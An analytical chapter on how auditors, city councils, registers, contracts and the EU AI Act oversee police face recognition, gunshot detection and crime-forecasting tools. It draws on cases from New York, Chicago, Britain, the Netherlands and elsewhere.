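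The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says inspectors found that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face-recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to the news site Patch, as relayed by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Investigators had also used publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for the person they were looking for, against department policy. The inspectors made 17 recommendations.

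One division in New York ran about forty times as many searches a year as Miami's police, who ran 2,500 in four years, and about twice as many per resident. The comparison is rough, because an investigator may run several analyses on one picture. Still, the New York department's public policy gives little indication that so much of this work happens outside the section that is supposed to do it.

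The missing reviews covered roughly 8,700 analyses. This figure doesn't show how many analyses were wrong, since an unreviewed search may produce the right name and a supervisor who approves a search may check only that there is a case number. But a review means that a second person knows the search took place and can be asked about it later. This can help when the file is wrong, as in Williams's case, where it credited the wrong unit.

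Stand-in photographs damage accuracy more directly. Suppose a detective has a blurry still of a thief, decides that the thief looks like a certain actor, and submits a sharp publicity photograph of the actor. The software will return people who look like the actor. Their scores will be high because the photograph is clear, but the scores measure likeness to the actor, whom nobody suspects. Whether any of the candidates looks like the thief depends on the detective's original impression. A judge or defence lawyer who sees only the score could not notice the substitution, which is one reason to insist on seeing the probe image.

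The NYPD had been warned about this by 2019, when Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology reported that police had used a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson in place of a grainy image to get a lead. According to Fox 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, Garvie spent more than two years in litigation to obtain the 3,700 pages behind that finding, after the department first called the records exempt and then denied having any. The department answered that face recognition had helped it identify murderers, rapists and missing people. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that searching with a photograph of somebody else is a sound method.

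The 2022 inspectors recommended written limits on how officers could alter probe images. The department refused until February 2026. The 26,000 analyses date from 2025, so they can't show whether the new limits work.

The inspectors had also recommended regular internal audits of face recognition, but only for the Facial Identification Section, the unit that normally runs searches. The department agreed to those audits after the 2025 amendment, which the inspector general describes in the same terms. An audit confined to that section would have missed the Intelligence Division. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the current public policy, describes searches against arrest and parole photographs, and an auditor who assumed the department ran no other searches would look in the wrong place. The inspectors learned where to look from a complaint by defence lawyers, who had a client and a set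 of internal records.

The Legal Aid Society told The Chief that it had seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. This is one organisation's count in one city, while the published national lists total at least 17. The national total is too low unless most of the seven are already on those lists. The NYPD said it was reviewing the November report, and its formal reply is due by mid-February 2027.

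State auditors had earlier found that the NYPD had set no standard for how accurate face recognition had to be, according to *State Audit Recommends Stronger Oversight of NYC's Artificial Intelligence Programs*. The department's policy acknowledged that the technology could be biased, particularly against people who were not white men. Its guidelines were part of its general surveillance rules and did not address some of the risks particular to AI.

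A missing accuracy standard is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. A department that decides in advance to accept, for example, one false alarm in 500 searches must measure its false-alarm rate and act if the rate is higher. Without such a limit, the department can accept any result. In November 2023 the NYPD updated its policy's section on unequal effects to reflect what it called major improvements in the technology's accuracy. General improvements in the technology don't show how well the NYPD's own version performs.

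### The British regulator's audits

Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, began a series of audits of police face recognition in 2025. It can compel audits but usually arranges them by agreement. Before the first audit, of the South Wales and Gwent forces, it agreed the scope with the police, Computer Weekly reported.

ICO (2025) examined how the two forces governed live facial recognition and searches made after the event. Its auditors looked at staff training, how long the forces kept personal information, and the risk assessments that data-protection law requires. They also commented on a pilot in which officers photograph people with a mobile device and check the pictures against a database on the spot. Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reported that the auditors found a "high level of assurance" in the forces'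 processes.

According to Computer Weekly, the published summary listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but not what the recommendation was. The police side responded that face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and that there had been no false alerts for several years. The claim about false alerts is more informative, because a force can count only the wrongful arrests it has discovered.

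Police forces can have good processes and still use inaccurate software. The ICO published the favourable findings of the first audit in August 2025, and that November it learned of the bias in the software that searches the Police National Database. This did not make the audit wrong, because the ICO had not set out to test an algorithm, and South Wales and Gwent did not depend on that database for all their searches. But a reader who saw only the headline, that police use of face recognition complied with the law, could easily have concluded that somebody had checked whether the software worked equally well on everyone.

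The public seems to want checks on accuracy more than checks on training or bias. In ICO research, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police face recognition, while 35% named officer training and 33% named safeguards against bias. An auditor who reads policies and training records is well placed to judge officer training, but much less able to judge accuracy or safeguards against bias.

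Essex Police had paused its live cameras over possible bias before the ICO's auditors arrived, so the pause is evidence that it is useful for a police force to test its own equipment, but little evidence of what the audit added. At Leicestershire Police, the ICO audited only retrospective searches because the force was not using live cameras at the time.

By the summer of 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Some recommendations were legal requirements and others were good practice. They covered clear responsibility at senior level, deleting data once police no longer needed it, checking that the systems were accurate, and reducing the risk of bias. The ICO was working with the National Police Chiefs'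 Council to get every force using the technology to follow them.

Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that live face recognition could help police prevent and detect crime, but warned that a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest.

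British forces accepted all of the ICO's recommendations, while the NYPD at first accepted none of its inspectors' recommendations. This is partly because the ICO stayed close to existing legal duties, while New York's inspectors asked for more than the law required. "Accepted in part" also covers a wide range of responses, and a force can take years to carry out a recommendation it has accepted. Completion matters more than acceptance, and the ICO will have to go back to the forces to learn how many of its 107 recommendations they have completed.

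The ICO postponed its audit of London's Metropolitan Police, the largest force in the country, and published it in November 2026. It made 29 recommendations, more than the average for the five earlier forces. In the meantime, the ICO had received a records request for twelve months of its correspondence with the force about face recognition. It released some of the material and withheld the rest (*IC-493226-Q1V1*, 2026). Regulators need to be able to talk frankly with the organisations they supervise, but this meant that the regulator, too, held information that the public couldn't see.

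Unlike New York's inspector general, the ICO has binding powers, and it used them against the Met that autumn in a different matter. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO gave the force a reprimand, which is a formal criticism, and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform on which shops report crime. An enforcement notice orders an organisation to take particular steps, and the ICO can fine an organisation that doesn't comply. The ICO could issue such a notice over face recognition if a force broke data-protection law, but it would be harder to use one against a force that kept good records and lawfully ran mediocre software.

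### Gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter's software and staff decide which loud bangs to report to the police as gunfire. Auditors found gunshot detection easier to study than face recognition in one respect, because police normally go to the place named in an alert and record what they find.

In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general, whose office is independent of the police, examined dispatch data from the city's emergency centre and police reports of street stops. Between January 2020 and May 2021, the city sent officers to 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter had classified as probable gunshots. The records included an outcome for 41,830 of them, and officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of those (10.9%). The inspectors could tie at least one documented street stop to only 2.1% of all the alerts.

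They also read officers' accounts of other stops, in which some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or frisking a person. This is a poor reason because Chicago had installed the sensors in only some police districts, so a neighbourhood without them could have no alerts however much shooting there was. And if officers find evidence after about one alert in nine, they can infer little about a passer-by from the number of alerts in the area.

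ShotSpotter replied that nothing in the report reflected badly on its accuracy, which it put at 97%. The two percentages measure different things. Suppose police respond to 100 alerts. At 11 they find shell casings, a victim or some other sign of a shooting. At three they discover that the noise was a firework and tell the company. At the other 86 they find nothing.

| How to count | Alerts treated as correct | Result |
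|---|---|---|
| Only alerts with evidence of a shooting | 11 | 11% |
| Every alert that police didn't report as a mistake | 97 | 97% |

The dispute is over the 86 alerts for which officers found no evidence of a shot. The company is right that finding nothing doesn't prove there was no shot. A gunman may use a revolver, which keeps its casings, or fire from a moving car, and officers can miss small pieces of metal in the dark. But the company's method of measuring accuracy assumes that customers notice mistakes and report them. An officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether a gun or a backfiring car made the sound, so he has no mistake to report. The real accuracy could be anywhere between the two figures.

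The inspectors asked what the city got for its money, and concluded that the data did not show the alerts to be of much use in investigating gun crime. They did not claim to have measured the sensors' accuracy, and their conclusion stands even if the sensors are excellent, since a real shot that leaves no evidence, victim or witness gives a detective very little to work with. The conclusion does not cover one possible benefit, reaching a wounded person sooner when nobody has called for help.

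New York City's comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, reached a similar result in June 2024. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts.

| Outcome, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

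The system was meeting its contractual target almost everywhere in the city. The target was to avoid missing incidents 90% of the time. A detector can do well on such a target by reporting almost every bang it picks up, but officers then spend time on the extra alerts. The comptroller estimated that they spent over 400 hours this way in one month. The NYPD was partly at fault because it had agreed to a target that did not count the errors most likely to waste its officers' time.

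The company, by then called SoundThinking, again objected to using confirmed shootings to measure accuracy, and the NYPD also defended the system. Neither side could settle the dispute with police records. A tester could get closer to an answer by firing live rounds and setting off fireworks at known times and places, without telling the company's reviewers which was which, and counting how many of each they reported as gunfire.

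New York and Chicago then made opposite decisions on much the same evidence. The comptroller had advised the NYPD not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the department renewed it that December for another three years, at about $22 million. Chicago kept the service for three more years after the inspectors' findings, then ended it in September 2024 because a new mayor, Brandon Johnson, had promised voters he would.

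### The Dutch police forecasts

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the national government's spending and performance, audited nine government algorithms in May 2022. It chose the algorithms itself and tested them against a framework it had already published. The auditors looked at who was responsible for each algorithm, the model and its data, privacy, and computer security, and considered ethical questions in each of these areas. Organisations could therefore see in advance what the auditors would ask, unlike the NYPD officials who drafted policies for a general statute.

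Three of the nine algorithms met the basic requirements. The six that failed included the police's Crime Anticipation System, which divides the country into squares 125 metres wide and forecasts where burglaries and similar crimes are likely. The auditors criticised, among other things, its lack of proper checks for bias.

The Dutch police built the system themselves, first in Amsterdam, and began using it nationally in 2017. No company held the code, so trade secrecy can't explain why nobody had done those checks, which address the same questions outsiders asked about PredPol.

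The Court of Audit reports to parliament and cannot order a ministry or the police to change anything. It returned to the subject in October 2024 with a survey of AI across the national government. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Because the organisations reported their own systems, the survey would have missed any they did not think of as AI. The results suggest that the 2022 audit had not made risk assessments routine. An ordinary assessment should also have caught the problem the auditors originally found with the police.

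### Who could make the police change

The audits differed most in how close the auditors came to measuring errors, and in what they could do about a bad result.

| Audit | Did auditors measure errors? | Could they order a change? |
|---|---|---|
| New York face recognition, 2026 | No error rate reported | No |
| ICO audits of British forces | No, they checked whether the forces had | Yes, for breaches of data-protection law |
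| Chicago gunshot detection, 2021 | Partly, through what officers found | No |
| New York gunshot detection, 2024 | Partly, through what officers found | No |
| Dutch algorithms, 2022 | No, they checked whether the police had | No |

Auditors leave some hard questions unanswered, in large part because of their instructions. The POST Act required New York's inspector general to compare what police did with what they had published, and data-protection law gave the ICO a list of duties about personal information. Neither law required them to measure how often the software picked the wrong person. Examining records also takes much less work than measuring errors.

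When the police did change course, someone with more power than the auditor was usually responsible. New York's council turned recommendations the police had rejected into law, and Chicago's mayor let a contract end. The audits helped New York's council by supplying wording for the law and a public list of refusals. Correcting a tool this way is slow and depends on politicians taking an interest. But it has an advantage over a binding order from an auditor, because voters can remove a council that gets the balance between crime and privacy wrong.

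An audit may have more effect if it comes before a political decision. In Seattle, New York University's Policing Project reviewed the police department's Real Time Crime Center, which combines surveillance feeds. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the reviewers recommended requiring investigators to get a warrant before searching the footage. A judge would then consider a search before it happened, whereas most of the other audits examined records of past searches. Seattle's police chief resigned from the Policing Project's board before the review came out. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, though a critic could still question how the group was chosen.

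New York's inspector general could come closer to measuring errors without any new power over a software company. The office could trace the outcomes of a random sample of the roughly 8,700 unreviewed analyses. It could also ask the Legal Aid Society for the files of its seven clients and check whether the NYPD had recorded any of those matches as mistakes. If it had not, the inspectors would know that the department's error count was too low and have a rough idea of where to look for other errors.

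## Public registers, impact reports and approval before use

Most audits examine a tool after police have used it on thousands of people, but some laws apply earlier. The weakest require police to publish a description of a new tool. Stronger ones let elected officials refuse the purchase. The EU bans some uses and requires a judge's permission for others.

### New York's published policies

New York City passed the POST Act in 2020 after years of resistance from the NYPD, according to City & State (2023). The act works by giving notice:

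1. At least 90 days before using a new surveillance tool, the department posts a draft impact and use policy on its website.
2. The public has 45 days to comment.
3. The police commissioner must consider the comments and has another 45 days to publish the final policy.
4. The department can start using the tool.

Nobody outside the department can prevent the fourth step. The Policing Project asked the city council to require council approval of each policy and to add ways of enforcing the act. The council did neither when it amended the act in April 2025.

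Public comments have had some effect. In its draft policy on face recognition, the department claimed that the software did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. It removed the claim after commenters pointed out that these terms had no standard definition. The claim was wrong by any ordinary definition, since modern face recognition relies on neural networks. Michael Gerber testified for the department in February 2025 that it had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025).

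The 2025 amendment, New York City Council's *Local Law 56 of 2025* (2025), requires separate policies for tools that differ in function. Each policy must name the maker, the product and every outside body with access to the data, and describe any unequal effects of the tool itself. The original act required a description only of the policy's unequal effects, and the NYC Department of Investigation found in 2022 that only five of 36 policies went beyond that. The police can withhold a maker's or product's name if publishing it would endanger people or interfere with an active investigation, but they must explain why. They can't withhold it from the Department of Investigation, which may announce that they were wrong to withhold it from the public.

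The council gave the police 270 days to comply, and the police published the rewritten policies on February 4, 2026, at the end of that period. The face-recognition policy covers some of what a resident or defence lawyer might ask.

| Question | Answer in the policy |
|---|---|
| Who makes the software? | DataWorks Plus and Idemia, with no product names or versions |
| Whose photographs does it search? | People with arrest or parole photographs, except from sealed arrests |
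| How many photographs is that? | No figure |
| Who reviews a match? | The investigator who ran the search, other investigators and a supervisor |
| Can police search other photographs? | Only if three senior officials approve it for a specific case |
| Do police ask a court first? | No |
| How often do police search? | No figure |
| What score does a candidate need? | No figure |
| How often is the result wrong? | No figure, only a reference to federal testing |

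The amended law requires product names as well as makers, but the policy omits product names without giving a reason. Product names matter because a test result applies only to the version tested. The NYPD also states that nobody has ever been arrested solely because of a face-recognition result. That could be true even if officers regularly arrested people based on a match and a witness who agreed with it, which is little better evidence than a match alone.

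Under the policy, investigators attach a "possible match report", with the probe image, to the case file. A lawyer in the position of Ray Dunn's could therefore ask for that report by name in every case that involves video. But the policy does not list the other candidates among the report's contents, so the lawyer would have to ask for them separately.

A companion law should supply some of the missing figures. New York City Council's *Local Law 55 of 2025* (2025) requires the department to publish a yearly audit that counts requests for face searches, possible matches, rejected images and searches without a match, with separate totals for felonies and misdemeanours. The council's announcement had promised audits twice a year. Police must also keep a copy of every image they alter, so a lawyer can compare it with the original. The law doesn't require them to count arrests or wrong matches,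 so the department could comply and never find out how often its searches pointed to an innocent person.

The policy refers the public to the state's records law for other information, but requests under that law may take a long time. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) describes years of denials, appeals and litigation that could end with a court holding the police commissioner in contempt.

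A published policy can also be wrong. In December 2024 the inspector general reported on the NYPD's drone policy, which stated that a single unit operated and supervised all drone flights. Several units had their own drone programmes, and the policy left out some capabilities, including mapping and a device for smashing glass, amNewYork reported. The inspectors found these errors by comparing the policy with what officers did, but residents could not have noticed them from the policy alone.

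### Registers of government algorithms

A register lists many tools in one place, usually in less detail than New York's policies. New York also has one, under a 2022 law requiring city agencies to report the algorithms they use. At a hearing in October 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez pointed out that the NYPD's entry listed DataWorks as its face-recognition supplier, although public materials suggested that it also used another company's tools. The official representing the city's technology office had no insight into which tools or vendors the police used, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on NYPD's reporting of facial recognition tools* (2024). An office can't catch omissions if it only compiles what agencies send it.

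Federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, which sets rules for "high-impact" uses, those in which the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and forecasting crime. Agencies must test a high-impact tool before using it and write an impact assessment. Once it is in use, they must monitor it, train its operators, keep humans responsible for its decisions and, where appropriate, give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool.

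The memo gives federal police several ways to avoid some of its requirements. It does not cover national security systems, and agencies can keep sensitive law-enforcement information out of their public inventories. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool after finding that complying would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, although the agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. An agency can also decide that a use on the high-impact list isn't high-impact. Police may be tempted to do this with face recognition, because if they treat each match as only an investigative lead, they can argue that it is never a principal basis for an arrest. That argument would be technically correct in Dunn's case, although without the match nobody would have shown his photograph to the clerk.

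An agency can't list a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) track which outside face-recognition systems its employees use in investigations. In December 2023 an interim Justice Department policy required such tracking. The department then put its final policy on hold, and the ATF did not draft one of its own. In March 2026 GAO still counted the recommendation as only partly addressed.

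Britain's central government introduced a standard form for describing its algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in 2021 and later made it mandatory for its departments. Each record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, who is responsible for it and what part people play in the decision. Police forces don't have to file records, though the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces volunteered one for software that assesses the risk of further domestic abuse. A House of Lords committee recommended a compulsory register of police algorithms in 2022, but the government did not create one. Amnesty's map of British forces that use crime prediction provides some of the information a register would, but Amnesty can't compel a force to answer.

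### Votes before purchase

According to *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026), New York police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require. More than twenty American cities and counties now require elected officials to vote before police acquire a surveillance tool. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these laws in 2016.

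Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance is among the strictest. Police need the council's approval before they seek a grant, accept a donation, buy a tool, use it for a new purpose or agree to get data from someone else's tool. They first submit an impact report and a draft use policy to a commission of residents, which advises the council. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to civil liberties, and that no alternative that is less intrusive would work as well. The police then report every year on how they used it. Residents can sue over violations, and the city can't sign a non-disclosure agreement that conflicts with the ordinance.

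These rules address two of the older ways of keeping police technology secret. Palantir gave New Orleans a data-analysis system without a vote, which a company could not do in Oakland. Oakland's police also could not promise the FBI that they would hide a stingray from the council.

Nobody keeps a national count of how often councils refuse police requests, but outright refusals seem to be rare. Oakland banned city use of face recognition in 2019 and later banned predictive policing. In December 2024, Nashville's council fell one vote short of approving Fusus, a system that would have connected private cameras to the police. By contrast, San Diego's council approved street-light cameras with plate readers in 2023, although the city's own privacy board had voted against them, and Oakland's council approved a contract with Flock in December 2025 after a long dispute.

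A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. Councils may be approving requests with little scrutiny, police may be dropping proposals they expect to lose, or councils may be attaching conditions before voting yes. A researcher would need to see the proposals that police abandoned, and those seldom leave a public record.

Councils can also vote before they have much evidence. Seattle's council approved the police department's Real Time Crime Center in 2024. The outside audit that recommended warrants did not come out until November 2026, as Barnett reported. A council could instead approve a tool for one year and require an independent evaluation before renewing it.

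Voters can weaken these laws too. In 2019, San Francisco passed an ordinance requiring approval before police use new surveillance tools. In March 2024, its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new tool for a year before asking for approval of a policy. By then the city may have paid for the tool, trained officers on it and used it in live cases, which makes refusing approval much harder.

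### Conditions in the contract

A council that approves a tool can decide what the company must promise in return. This may be the easiest time to prevent secrecy, because the company wants the sale and no trial yet depends on what it discloses. Five clauses would deal with problems that came to light only after police had bought or used a tool.

| Clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The company supplies error rates for the installed version, measured on images like those the police will use, and retests after each update | British police kept using an old version of Cognitec's software, and its tests used clear photographs |
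| The police own the complete use log and keep it when the contract ends | Departments that stopped paying for PredPol said they could no longer see which forecasts officers had followed |
| Nothing in the contract limits what police may tell a judge, prosecutor or defendant | Clearview's terms barred its results from court filings |
| The company gives defence experts and auditors a working copy, under a protective order where necessary | Ohio prosecutors could not hand over Cybercheck's code because they did not have it |
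| The company may not sell police data, or use it for other purposes without permission | Inspectors in New York worried in 2022 that vendors might own, share or sell it, according to Biometric Update |

The fourth clause would have made the most difference in the Ohio cases. If the county had had a contractual right to the software, prosecutors could hardly have argued that the software was not reasonably available to them, and the court would not have needed to decide whether the company acted for the state.

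Amsterdam developed standard contract clauses that require algorithm suppliers to explain how their systems work and let the city inspect them. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started, publishes a fact sheet on which vendors describe an AI product's data, performance and limitations. Shared terms help small police departments, which can't make a national company rewrite its contract on their own but might if a few hundred of them ask for the same terms.

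If a company breaks its contract with a city by refusing to give a defence expert a copy of its software, the defendant normally can't sue, because the defendant isn't a party to the contract. The city could sue, but may not want a dispute with a supplier that its police rely on. A city can reduce this problem by putting the same conditions into its approval ordinance, so that a resident can ask a court to enforce them. The ordinance should also cover free trials, since Cybercheck's sales staff ran cases for police departments that had paid nothing.

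### The EU's bans and its non-public register

The EU's AI Act goes beyond notice and local votes. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime when objective and verifiable facts already link them to it.

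The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Chicago's first list of likely homicide victims scored people on their arrest records and their links to people who were later killed. A police force could call those facts objective, but a critic could answer that being arrested with a future victim does not link anyone to a crime. The ban also does not generally cover forecasts about places. PredPol's maps would probably have been lawful, and the Dutch police system that failed its audit in 2022 also forecasts places.

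The act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its gallery. And it restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. A member state must first pass a law allowing it, and police may then use it only to:

- search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
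- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of a listed set of serious crimes, punishable by at least four years in prison.

Police must complete an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and ask within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. No American approval ordinance requires a judge's permission for each deployment in this way.

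Searches made after the event, like the one that found Dunn, come under looser rules. Police need authorisation within 48 hours, except when they use the software to identify a suspect for the first time, based on facts directly linked to the crime. That exception covers most of what detectives want from face recognition, so it would probably cover the search that found Dunn. But the act also requires police to document each use in the case file, and it forbids them from basing a decision that harms a person solely on the software's output. The documentation rule would help someone in Dunn's position more than the authorisation rule, because their lawyer could see the record of the search.

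That rule doesn't apply yet, though the act's bans do. The rule is one of the act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include most of the police tools the act regulates, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

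The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems, but police, border and asylum agencies register theirs in a secure section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. Journalists and defence lawyers therefore can't look up which systems a force has registered. New York's amended law, by contrast, requires the police to publish a product's name unless they can justify withholding it, and the inspector general can see the name in any case. The New York rule protects sensitive names nearly as well and gives residents much more information.

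### Three ways round the rules

Police can avoid notice by putting a new device under an old policy. In 2021 the NYPD tried out Digidog, a remotely operated four-legged robot, under its existing policy for "situational awareness cameras". The city ended the trial after public protests. In April 2023 Mayor Eric Adams announced the robot's return, along with a security robot for the subway and a launcher that fires GPS trackers at moving cars.

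The NYPD published no new policy for any of five tools it introduced that year, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024). For four of them, it added notes to existing policies on the day of the announcement. It added nothing for the fifth, Digidog, saying that the camera policy already covered it. The public therefore did not get 90 days' notice or a chance to comment. The inspectors accepted that notes were the right method for the other four tools, though the notes left out required information, but concluded that Digidog needed its own policy.

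Local Law 56 now closes most of this gap with a rule based on whether a tool has a different function. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) gives Digidog and two similar robots a separate policy. The department's online list, NYPD's *POST Act*, includes three other policies that the department split from broader ones on the same day. The list gives no comment period for any of the four. The last comment period for nearly all the older policies closed in February 2021. The only later one, for a tool called Transaction Intercept, ended in January 2026.

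The amended law leaves part of the gap open because a tool with the same function but a different maker needs only an update to the existing policy. The police could replace their face-recognition software with another company's without 90 days' notice, even though one program may produce false matches for Black women far more often than another. The council could require notice and published test results whenever police change the algorithm that selects suspects.

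Police can also get around a ban by asking another force to run a search. The Washington Post reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco got neighbouring forces to run face recognition searches for them, although both cities had banned police use of the technology. It counted at least 13 such searches for Austin and five for San Francisco. Austin then rewrote its policy to prohibit the practice. San Francisco's ban already covered information obtained from the technology, so better wording alone won't solve the problem. A complete rule would bar police from requesting or using any search they couldn't lawfully run themselves, and require them to log every request to another agency and its result.

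New York has the same weakness inside its own government. A Legal Aid Society lawyer testified that the city's fire department ran a search with Clearview, which police policy prohibits (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society*, 2025). The policy states that the police have no agreement with outside bodies to run face searches on their behalf, but that wouldn't rule out an informal search by either side for the other. Local Law 56 requires the police to log some of the data they give to outsiders, but not the searches that outsiders run for them.

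Police can also rely on a privately run camera network. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allows face recognition only for certain serious crimes, and the images go to a state centre where examiners review the results. Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a non-profit with its own cameras, compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. It had no contract with the city, so the council had no agreement to approve. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were lawful.

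The New York law would probably also miss such a network. It covers technology "operated by or at the direction of the department", and a private group that chooses its own watchlist could argue that it takes no direction from police. A better definition would cover any system from which police regularly receive results, whether or not they pay for it. Police would then need approval before accepting the alerts, and would have to log each one. The rule would not cover a witness who recognises a wanted man and phones the police, but it should cover a casino that routinely sends them face matches, like the one behind an arrest in Reno.

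### The police case against advance disclosure

Police object to public lists of tools, as they object to telling defendants, because criminals might learn to avoid detection. The safety exception in Local Law 56 covers the most sensitive details, such as the model of a hidden recorder. The objection to disclosing whole categories of tools is much weaker. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, from London's Metropolitan Police, states that the force puts up clear signs wherever it uses live cameras, and that the cameras have led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. People with a strong reason to avoid the cameras still walk past them. Some others presumably see the signs and turn back, but the arrest figures can't show how many.

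The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, also warns against over-regulating technology that catches dangerous offenders. He reports that in one year the cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is a very low rate, about one false alert per 250,000 faces. But the Met could defend its cameras in court because it had a published policy for the judges to examine, which a secret programme would have lacked. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against the South Wales force because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges in the Met's case found that its policy had clear and precise safeguards.

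Delay is a stronger objection. A 90-day wait matters if police need a new tool this week to find a kidnapped child, and a council vote can take longer. Oakland's ordinance deals with this by letting police use an unapproved tool in an emergency, provided they stop when the emergency ends and report what they did. For ordinary purchases, three months is short compared with the years a force usually keeps a system.

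Police also cite public support, which Rowley puts at about 80% of Londoners for live face recognition. If support is that strong, police have little reason to fear a vote. A council might still refuse a tool that most residents would accept after hearing the evidence, but police can present that evidence at the hearing. San Francisco's voters loosened their city's rules when they thought the rules went too far.
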